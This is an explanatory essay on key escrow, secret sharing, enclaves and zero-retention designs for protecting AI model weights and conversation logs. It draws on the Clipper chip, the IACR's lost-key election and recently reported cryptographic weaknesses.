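Cutting a key into three pieces would be a poor way to share it, because opening the file would take all three pieces and a thief with two would have only the last third left to guess. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 19 becomes 2. The developer picks a random slope, in this case 4, and uses the line

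f(x) = 7 + 4x (modulo 17).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The trustees receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- The first trustee gets f(1) = 11.
- The second gets f(2) = 15.
- The third gets f(3) = 19, which becomes 2.

If the second trustee loses its share, the first and third still have the points (1, 11) and (3, 2). Between them, x rises by 2 and the value changes by 2 − 11 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Moving back one step from the first point gives 11 − 4 = 7, the secret.

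A trustee acting alone learns nothing about the secret. The first trustee knows only that the line passes through (1, 11). A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 11, a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 10, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Because the developer chose the slope at random, each secret remains as likely as it was before the trustee saw its share, and more computing power wouldn't help.

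For a threshold of three, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree. A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Each share is about as long as the key, so each trustee needs to store only about 32 bytes, even for a two-terabyte model. But the scheme can't prevent the person who splits a key from secretly keeping a copy.

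### How many trustees should have to agree?

Any trustee might lose its share or let it leak through theft, bribery or carelessness. Requiring more trustees to agree makes a leaked share less dangerous but a lost one more dangerous. The table below uses illustrative rates: over the life of a deposit, each trustee has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 2% chance of letting an outsider get it, independently of the other trustees.

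| Design | Chance that nobody can open the deposit | Chance that an outsider can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

Under 3-of-3, the deposit is lost if any trustee loses its share. If each trustee has a 95% chance of keeping its share safe, the chance that all three do is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The remaining 14.3% risk of loss is almost three times the risk with one holder. An outsider is extremely unlikely to obtain all three shares. The 2-of-3 design is safer than one holder against both loss and outside access, because two trustees would have to fail in the same way. The 3-of-5 design is safer still, but it adds two more trustees to pay, audit and reach in an emergency.

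The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had a problem in 2025 with a 3-of-3 scheme, in which all three key holders are needed to decrypt. It was electing three directors and four officers using Helios, an online encrypted voting system. Each of the three election committee members held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result so that no two could collude to read the votes or decide the outcome (IACR, 2025). Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Two members then supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could read the result.

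The IACR voided the election and started another on 21 November with the same candidates and voters. It changed the rule to 2-of-3 and promised clearer written procedures for the trustees. Turner reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that Michel Abdalla, then the association's president, replaced him.

A commenter on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) asked whether any two trustees could now collude to read the votes. They could, although the original rule was meant to prevent this. Another commenter recommended requiring three of five keys, which would stop two trustees from reading the votes and would still allow decryption if two keys were lost.

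The IACR could ask its members to vote again. A developer that lost its only copy of a retired model could train another but would be very unlikely to get the same weights. If it lost the only key to a set of logs, it could not recreate them.

### When one government can order every trustee

The table's figures depend on the trustees failing independently, but a government with authority over all of them can make them fail together. If there is a 1% chance that it forces every trustee to release its share outside the agreed conditions, the risk of improper opening rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% under 2-of-3, and from 0.008% to about 1% under 3-of-5. Adding trustees in the same country barely helps, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from that one government. Trustees can also lose their shares at the same time, for instance if they all use the same faulty storage product.

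Bellare and Goldwasser worried that a trustworthy government could set up an escrow and a later one could use it to recover everybody's keys at once. They saw the same danger inside companies, where new managers might suddenly start reading employees' files.

Placing trustees in several countries solves part of this problem. A 3-of-5 escrow could have two trustees in the United States, two in Germany and one in Japan. No government could then get three shares from trustees in its own country alone. It would need help from another country, whose courts might refuse. The deposit could also still be decrypted if both trustees in one country lost their shares.

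But any two of those countries could together open the deposit or block its opening, which in effect makes the escrow 2-of-3 among governments, and close allies may cooperate readily. An American judge with good grounds for opening the deposit would also need help from abroad. A trustee's location may matter less than it seems, because a court might be able to compel a foreign trustee through its American parent company.

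Foreign trustees also do not protect a model that is still in service, because a government can pressure the developer instead.

### Making every opening costly

Shamir also proposed partial escrow, in which the government receives most of a key but must find the rest by trying possible combinations. With 50 bits missing, opening one record would take up to about a quadrillion attempts. A government could do that for a few suspects but would struggle to for a whole population.

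Bellare and Goldwasser identified several weaknesses in this idea. The government cannot check that the bits it received are genuine. In some versions, it can find the missing bits before it obtains the escrowed ones, an attack they call "early recovery". It could then do the slow work in advance and read everything as soon as the trustees released their shares.

Their solution was to put the whole key inside a "time capsule", a puzzle that takes a chosen amount of computation to solve, and to split the capsule among the trustees. Nobody can start solving the puzzle until enough trustees combine their pieces. A thief who stole the assembled capsules would still have to solve each one.

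A later approach does without trustees. Wright (2018), who developed it with Mayank Varia, gives the cost of decrypting n messages as

C = I + M × n,

where I is the cost of a single entry puzzle and M is the cost of a further puzzle for each message. The researchers' estimates, reported by GCN (2018), were $100 million to several billion dollars for the entry puzzle and $1,000 to $1 million for each message. At the lowest figures, ten messages would cost just over $100 million and a million messages would cost $1.1 billion. With a price of $1 million per message, reading a million messages would cost more than $1 trillion. Varia suggested replacing the entry puzzle every year or two, which would make the government pay the entry cost again.

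The version closest to an AI company's logs is in Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, which applies the method to a network provider's records of connections between computers. The provider chooses how difficult the puzzles are, aiming to allow ordinary investigations while making mass surveillance too expensive. An AI company could treat old conversations the same way.

Protecting logs with costly puzzles favours whoever has the most money. A foreign intelligence service that stole the encrypted logs could pay to read them, while a local police force with a valid warrant might not be able to. Computation also gets cheaper, so a puzzle set today will protect a log less well in ten years. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, doubt that investigators would accept prohibitive costs and point out that puzzles do little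 to reveal theft or subtler misuse.

Costly opening makes even less sense for weights. It is meant to stop people from opening records in bulk, but a model's weights are a single valuable file. A rival state might pay $1 million to open the weights of a model that cost far more to train.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes limiting investigators' access to devices by requiring other people's help rather than by making access expensive. Investigators would need help from custodians and randomly chosen delegates, so they could not open many devices without involving many people. If logs were protected this way, requests would be harder to keep secret because each one would involve people with no prior connection to the case.

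### Making openings visible

Courts often keep surveillance orders secret so that suspects do not find out about them, but this secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. They also note that much of what the public knows about the scale of surveillance requests comes from companies' voluntary reports. Google, for example, reported 27,850 requests from US agencies in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts.

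One proposal is a public ledger that people can add entries to but not delete them from. When a judge issues a secret order, the court posts a commitment to it and the date the secrecy ends. The investigating agency then posts a commitment to its request for data, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which proves that the request matches an order without revealing anything else. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the secrecy ends, the judge can publish the order, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

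The courts can also publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge splits their figures into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the total together. The judges' figures stay private as long as at least one court's server remains secure.

Trustees in an AI escrow could refuse to release a share until a matching entry appeared on the ledger. They would then notice a forged order, because no court would have posted a commitment to it. But the ledger would reduce secrecy somewhat, since in a quiet district a new entry alone might warn a criminal group that someone is watching it. The ledger also fails if the agency and the company collude and post either nothing or matching false entries. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the judge who later sees the data as evidence and can ask for the missing records.

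Green and colleagues try to build this check into the encryption itself. They argue that ordinary escrow has three weaknesses. It requires a store of valuable keys that must be accessible to investigators and secure against hostile states. Someone who steals a key can use it without leaving a trace. The system's operators can also abuse it.

In their design, investigators who obtain a warrant from a judge must "activate" it before they can decrypt the messages it covers. They do this by publishing a proof that the warrant follows rules fixed in advance, such as a limit on the number of targets, along with whatever information about the warrant the system requires to be public. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* describes the goal as mathematics that makes the master key unusable unless the warrant complies with the rules and the audit trail exists.

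This works only for messages sent after the warrant takes effect. The sender's software downloads the latest warrant information in a hidden form and encrypts a second copy of each message. Investigators can read that copy only if an active warrant covers the message.

Opening older messages with the same guarantee is much harder, because the sender encrypted them before anyone knew which ones a warrant would cover. Doing so would require extractable witness encryption, which locks data so that only someone with proof of a stated fact can open it, in this case that investigators had published a valid warrant. The researchers consider a fully general version of this encryption unlikely to exist. They also proved that any system with their guarantees for older messages would provide a form of extractable witness encryption, so a different construction would not avoid the problem.

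Stored logs count as old messages in this sense. For now, a company that wants outsiders to be able to open last year's logs must rely on trustees to insist on an audit trail. Green and colleagues say they are not proposing a system for real-world use.

Better cryptography also would not answer every objection to access. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that people who treat privacy only as a matter of security would have little basis for objecting to a surveillance system that worked as intended.

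### Inspection without handing over a copy

A regulator can test a model for dangerous biology advice without receiving its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a test of such an arrangement by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. The model, questions and code all went into an enclave, so the institute never saw the weights and Anthropic never saw the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

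The trial showed that a company and a government body can share control of an evaluation, but the method still needed scaling up for the largest frontier models. Scher and Thiergart add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Logs could work similarly. An investigator might ask how many accounts requested instructions for a particular toxin in March. Software in a protected environment would search the logs and release only the number. The trustees would approve questions instead of releasing keys. They would have to watch for narrow questions, such as a count of users in one village on one afternoon, that together identify one person.

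This approach also limits what an investigator can discover, because reading a whole conversation might reveal something important that they would never have thought to ask about. A count is weak evidence against a particular defendant, whose lawyers would want to examine the original record.

### Proposals to lock weights under an overseer's key

Model locking is the AI proposal closest to escrow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor beside each chip that would encrypt any weights leaving the chip during training. Researchers could train and test the model on authorised machines, but they could not deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body granted a key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and several parties might have to approve each release.

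Model locking would prevent theft and unapproved release. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. It also differs from a recovery escrow, because the overseer's key controls where the model can run but does not guarantee that anyone can restore a lost copy.

The hardware for such an escrow is still at the proposal stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains AI chips and an extra "guarantee processor" able to encrypt their data. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys, and can also be set to disable the chips permanently. This protects against theft but could also make the developer lose access to the model, so the developer would need a backup key stored elsewhere.

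The processor could also accept only updates that agreed parties had approved, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In the dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone, Apple alone could sign new software. If the processor's updates instead needed approval from several independent parties, a court that wanted to weaken the lock would have to order all of them to sign.

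Other researchers have tried to divide control of the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses giving each party a different subset of the weights, so that they have to cooperate to run the model. It also discusses cryptographic methods that let several parties compute together on data none of them can read, and lists the whole subject among the field's open problems. Splitting the weights directly gives weaker protection than Shamir's scheme, because every party receives a working part of the model and might be able to retrain the rest.

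In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) remove a small set of especially important weights from a model and use them as the key. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, accuracy without those weights fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. With the key restored, the models performed normally. The team tested image classifiers and older, smaller language models such as BERT, and assumed that an attacker would have limited suitable training data. A state or rival developer trying to repair a stolen frontier model might have far more.

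A model can also be made to work properly only on hardware that contains a secret key, as in an earlier system described in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). The paper presents such locks as a lighter alternative to established protections, which often slow a model down or need specialised equipment.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they thought most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still called for governments to fund pilot programmes for this kind of hardware and for software that protects weights, starting with voluntary use on the next generation of chips.

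## How can data be kept so that no one can decrypt it?

A company that prefers a no-recovery design to escrow can avoid recording the data, delete it on a schedule, destroy the key, leave the only key with the user, or keep the key inside hardware that cannot export it. These methods are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, since each leaves more that someone could open than the one before. But a careless deletion schedule can be weaker than a well-protected user key.

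### Keeping less data

Under zero data retention, the provider's machines hold a prompt in memory while the model answers it, then reuse that memory. Someone could read the prompt only if they got into the machine during those seconds or if the provider's software saved a copy by mistake. Error reports are a likely source of such copies, since engineers often set up a service to save whatever request made it crash.

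Apple tried to prevent its engineers from seeing users' requests in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that it left out remote shells and interactive debugging, the usual tools for looking inside a running server. An engineer dealing with an outage therefore has no command to display a user's request.

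Other copies may still exist, such as a conversation the customer saved or encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper recorded on its way to the server. Training also retains data, because a model's weights can preserve parts of the text it learned from. The security firm Trail of Bits accepted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple could avoid retaining data if it used the system only to run models, but not if it trained them there.

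A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can still read the last 30 days of them, and so can anyone who breaks in. Backups often last longer than the originals. If the company backs up its logs every night and keeps each backup for 90 days, a log deleted on day 30 survives until about day 120. Storage software also tends to mark deleted space as free and overwrite it later, so a specialist may be able to recover the logs before then. The company can also stop deleting logs, either by choice or under a court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025.

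### Destroying or giving up the key

An encrypted log may exist in dozens of places, including backups the company has forgotten. If every copy depends on one 256-bit key, the company can make them all unreadable by erasing that key. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every possible key.

The company then has to account for every copy of the key. Suppose 20 servers and backups hold one, and the company has a 99% chance of erasing each properly. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If a hardware security module generated the key and never exported it, there are far fewer copies to find. However, companies usually back up one module to another so that they don't lose their data if one fails.

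Destroying a key can also take time. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a master key, and anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during that period. The delay helps prevent accidental deletion, but the data remains recoverable until the wait ends.

Erasing a master key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable, so a company that wants to destroy records selectively needs many keys. If it encrypts each day's logs under a separate key, it can keep a rolling 30-day window by erasing the oldest key every morning.

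When only the user has the key, other people can still read the data if they unlock the user's device, compel the user to decrypt, or plant software that copies the key. If the customer is a business, a thief who takes over an administrator's account may be able to read everything. Many services sync keys between a user's devices through an Apple or Google account to make losing them less likely, but this gives an attacker another target.

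When a hardware security module generates a key internally, nobody knows the key, but anyone who takes over an account with permission to use the module can still decrypt the data. Protection is much stronger if the hardware lets only one known program use the key, which an enclave makes possible.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that it never reveals, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program inside it. It can then produce an attestation, which is a report containing the measurement, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

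A user's device checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches a program it trusts, and that the report contains a random number the device has just sent. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. A program that forwarded every prompt to the police would produce a valid report. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program.

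A company can use the same evidence to control its keys. Anthropic describes Confidential Inference, a design for running models on encrypted data, in which attestation determines which software may use the encryption keys. A modified program would have a different measurement, so the key service would not let it use the keys.

### An encrypted chat, step by step

Confer is an AI chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal. It combines an enclave with keys that stay on the user's device, as heise online's *Confer* explains. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, give more detail on the enclave steps, which they built into a research prototype. A chat of this kind works as follows:

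1. The user registers by creating a passkey, a login credential that the device protects with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device derives further keys from it and does not share them with Confer.
2. The device and the enclave agree on a temporary key for the session.
3. The device checks the attestation before it sends any of the conversation. In the prototype, the main processor and the graphics chip that runs the model both have to supply evidence.
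4. The device encrypts the prompt and sends it. The operator's ordinary software passes it along without being able to read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model on it and encrypts the answer.
6. The device decrypts the answer. If the service saves the conversation, it stores an encrypted copy that only the user's keys can open.

The model processes unencrypted text inside the enclave, so it runs at close to full speed. Biderman and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's H100 chip, attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat. After that, the enclave reduced the number of queries the machine could handle by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and GPU, which affects larger models less because they do more computing for each transfer. Frontier models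 run across many chips that constantly exchange data, so these figures may not hold for them.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute works similarly but skips the storage in step 6. VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution* lists the requirements Apple set itself. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and never retain it, and technical measures must enforce this without relying on outside components. Staff must have no special access that bypasses the protections, even during an incident. An attacker must not be able to target one user without a broad attack that others could detect, and outside researchers must be able to check the system.

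According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Apple's devices enforce the last of these by refusing to communicate with a server unless its software appears in a public log. Each request also passes through a relay that hides who sent it, which makes it harder to target a particular user. Fastly and Cloudflare operate the relay, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and steer that user's requests to a compromised machine.

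The same article describes a flaw that Trail of Bits found in Private Processing, a comparable service from Meta. A malicious server could give one user a distinctive key and then use it to recognise that user's requests. Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in the log, where everyone can see that all users have the same ones.

### Where OpenAI's safety system keeps the data

Confer and Apple show how a provider can answer a prompt without being able to read it later. But such a provider may miss attacks that are visible only across several conversations, which is why Anthropic keeps logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

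OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 as a way to catch such patterns while keeping zero data retention for business customers. Under zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted under the customer's keys. The company says its staff have no copy of those keys.

In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI a signal with the category and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI can restrict the customer on that basis. The customer gets the full alert and may share the underlying conversation to appeal, but OpenAI's staff cannot otherwise see the content, even after the system flags it.

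The automated systems still have to read the content, so some machine must be able to decrypt it. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement where that machine is, how it gets the key, or whether the customer can check its software. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. His talk abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, discusses enclaves and attestation as suitable tools and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until OpenAI publishes those details, outsiders have to trust its claim that the system works as described.

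The signal also discloses some information, though far less than a conversation would. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, each signal would be one of only 32 possibilities, or five bits. But a signal for "biological weapons, severe", attached to a named customer and a time, could be enough to start an investigation. Investigators could demand the signal from OpenAI and then go to the customer for the conversation.

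Whoever controls the detection rules also controls what the signals reveal. With a small change, a system that looks for cyberattacks could look for conversations about a particular politician or journalist. The customer could detect this only by inspecting the rules or noticing odd alerts.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He thinks the job of keeping evidence shifts from the provider to the customer.

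### Who could still get in?

Users of an enclave have to trust the company that made the chip, because that company could certify a false signing key and make an ordinary server look like an enclave. Users would then send their prompts to that server. Biderman and colleagues state that their design relies on NVIDIA and AMD, including both companies' firmware. Their demonstration also relied on Microsoft, because it ran on the Azure cloud's closed-source software.

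Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on chips it designed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending it to Google's cloud, using NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. This means trusting more companies, but it could make forgery harder if a user's device required valid evidence from several of them, since an attacker would then have to deceive or corrupt them all.

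A software update could also undo the design, since a government might order a provider to add code that copies prompts before encrypting the answers. Apple guards against this by publishing the software for every production version of its servers, and its devices will send data only to servers running published software (Willison, 2024). Researchers would therefore have a chance to notice if Apple changed the servers to comply with a secret order. But Apple also writes the phone software that checks the servers, so an order could target the phone instead.

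If a server keeps nothing, a malicious update can capture only future conversations. If the service stores chat history encrypted with the user's keys, an altered app could also copy those keys the next time the user signs in and decrypt years of old chats.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to people with physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks that used inexpensive equipment to observe data passing between a server's processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, recovered keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD say that their enclaves are not designed to stop such physical attacks. This is a serious gap for AI services because the data centre's operator has physical access and is one of the parties that enclaves are supposed to exclude.

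Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, argues that researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in enclaves and that the infrastructure for checking attestations doesn't work at scale. The blog still supports the technology and praises Signal for using it to hide users' contacts from Signal's own servers. An enclave can prevent casual access by staff and make many attacks harder, but a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware may still succeed.

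### When the encryption itself fails

A company that keeps encrypted data is relying on the encryption to hold for as long as the data is sensitive. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

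Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). American officials and both companies also saw no immediate threat to the public.

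The companies propose moving faster to post-quantum standards, which they say do not share the weaknesses. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers, and they replace today's public-key algorithms, which let two parties agree on a key or check a signature without first sharing a secret. The weaknesses are therefore probably in public-key cryptography, though neither company has said so.

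The research seems not to have broken at least one widely used public-key standard, RSA-2048, which online finance uses. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report.

Companies usually encrypt stored files with AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) still lists AES with 256-bit keys among its approved algorithms, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack affected no system in use.

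A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published separate research describing a theoretical quantum-computer attack on two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM researcher quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic still became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

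If someone has already copied encrypted data, the damage depends on how the parties exchanged the key. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded an encrypted chat in 2025, including the exchange in which the device and the server agreed on a temporary key. Both sides then erased that key, and the provider kept nothing. Biderman and colleagues note that temporary keys protect past conversations even if someone later steals a server's long-term key. But if the key exchange used one of the weakened algorithms, an attacker who knew how to exploit the weakness might be able to work out the temporary key from the recording. Zero data retention wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need the provider's copy.

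Stored logs have the same problem if the company encrypted their data keys with a public key, as in the escrow arrangement for logs. An attacker with a copy could recover the data keys without involving the trustees, even if the trustees' key had been destroyed. If AES alone protects both the logs and their keys, and no copy of the master key survives, the announced weaknesses probably make no difference.

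Re-encrypting a company's own files does nothing for copies already taken, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* reports. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Data is at risk if

x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long it will be until someone can break it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, so y is about half a year for them. A medical conversation might need to stay secret for 50 years. It would then be at risk if anyone could break the encryption within the next 50 and a half years. The weights of a commercial model may lose most of their value within a few years, which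 makes a much shorter period of protection sufficient.

Lyubashevsky recommends considering hybrid encryption, which combines algorithms based on different mathematics. If a session key depends on both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one, an attacker has to break both to recover the key.

Another weakness of attestation is that it depends on digital signatures. If an attacker could forge a chip maker's signature, a fake enclave would pass the device's checks. This would expose new conversations but not old recordings. The problem could be slow to fix. The NSA warned that the algorithms behind hardware signatures may be hard to update during a device's lifetime, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Some companies might have to replace their chips.

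### What "no one" can mean for weights

Machines have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so for a model in use, "no one can decrypt" can mean at most that no person can export the weights.

An enclave can come close to keeping data so that no one can decrypt it. *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, treats the confidentiality of the model and of users' data as separate goals. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a machine that receives the decryption key only after it passes attestation. The machine then decrypts the weights inside the enclave's protected memory, where its administrators cannot read them. Staff can send prompts to the model, but no approved program will give them the weights file.

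Somebody still decides which programs to approve. If a single executive could approve a new program, that executive could approve one that exports the weights. The developer could prevent this by requiring several independent parties to approve each change, as in the proposals for guarantee processors.

The protection must also begin before the model is deployed. Researchers save many intermediate copies during training and make compressed and specialised versions afterwards. If any of these is stored on an ordinary server, staff can take it, however well the enclave protects the final version. A strict no-export design would have to generate the weights inside protected hardware and keep every later copy there. That would obstruct research that needs direct access to the weights.

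The developer would also need a spare key in case the chip failed. Keeping the spare on a second protected chip avoids giving it to any person, although it adds another device to guard.

A developer can make a model's weights inaccessible to everyone only after retiring the model. It would have to destroy every key and every unencrypted copy, including backups, training checkpoints and any copies that cloud partners hold. This would be impossible if it had ever released the weights publicly. The developer might also decide to keep the weights, since there are reasons to preserve retired models.

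Proving that the weights are gone is harder than destroying them, because a court or regulator cannot inspect every drive that might contain a forgotten copy. The developer's evidence would be much stronger if the weights had never left protected hardware unencrypted and a hardware security module could attest that it had generated the key and never exported it. The developer could then show a log of the key's destruction and account for the few devices that ever held the key. If it had kept the weights on ordinary servers for years, it could show only that it had searched for copies and found none.

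## What does the record of earlier access schemes show?

Escrow for model weights has almost no track record, so the evidence on how access schemes fail comes from telephones, email and laptops. An American plan in the 1990s to escrow the keys of encrypted telephones failed before anyone had tested its safeguards much. Later cases, in which intruders misused wiretap systems or stole a powerful key, are better evidence of the danger. None of them involved the escrow described earlier, with several independent trustees, so they only partly apply to AI.

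### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the US government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip designed by the NSA. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

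Denning and Smid describe the system in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Denning, a computer scientist, reviewed the classified design for the government. Each chip contained a 32-bit identifying number, its own 80-bit key, and an 80-bit key common to all the chips. When technicians programmed a chip, a computer split the chip's own key into two shares. NIST kept one and the Treasury Department kept the other.

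The split used an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key is 1011. The computer picks a random share, say 0110, and compares it with the key to get the other share, 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, but either share alone is random bits. Both shares were needed to recover the key (a 2-of-2 threshold scheme), so losing either would have ended the government's access to that chip.

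A wiretap worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key under its own key, then added its identifying number and a 16-bit check value. It encrypted all 128 bits under the shared key and sent them with the call as a "Law Enforcement Access Field".
3. Investigators with legal authority intercepted the call. A special processor opened the access field with the shared key and read the chip's number.
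4. The investigators gave that number to both agencies, along with a certification of their authority. An officer from each agency brought its share on a disk.
5. The processor combined the shares into the chip's key, used that to decrypt the session key, and decrypted the call.

The chip's key could decrypt any call made with that device, including calls outside the period a warrant covered. Only procedure prevented investigators from decrypting those other calls. They had to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and send both agencies a confirmation. Nobody needed to see a key, and the officers who held the shares could not operate the processor.

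In 1994 Blaze found that the 16-bit check was too short, so a chip could accept an access field that was useless to investigators. Denning and Smid replied that exploiting this was impractical during live telephone calls and that later devices would be better protected.

Blaze doubts that a sounder check would have saved the scheme. Criminals had little reason to use encryption that the government had announced it could undo. The telephones cost more than $1,000 each, while software was starting to provide encryption for almost nothing. Buyers also had to trust a secret cipher. According to the notice adopting the standard (Federal Register, 1994), 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals objected that the government had proposed it without announcing the details of the escrow system. Replying to other comments, the government noted that the public did not have to use the standard.

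AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. The government tried revised schemes for several years, then gave up and relaxed its export controls on strong encryption around 2000. NIST did not withdraw the chip's standard, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), until October 2015. There is no public record of anyone stealing the escrowed keys, but so few people used AT&T's telephones that this is weak evidence of how well the agencies would have protected them.

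### What the critics expected to go wrong

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and security researchers examined the proposals that followed Clipper (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They started from what governments had asked for, which was that investigators could get access to nearly all encrypted data, at any hour and within two hours of asking, without the user finding out. Any such system needs keys that are extremely sensitive but constantly available, and it is hard to protect a key that many people must be able to use quickly.

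The size of the system would make this worse. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. For each request, the key holder would have to identify the officer, check the court order, find the right key, deliver it securely and keep a record. If one agency in a thousand sent a forged request each year, because of a corrupt officer or a stolen password, key holders would have to catch about 17 forgeries among many genuine requests.

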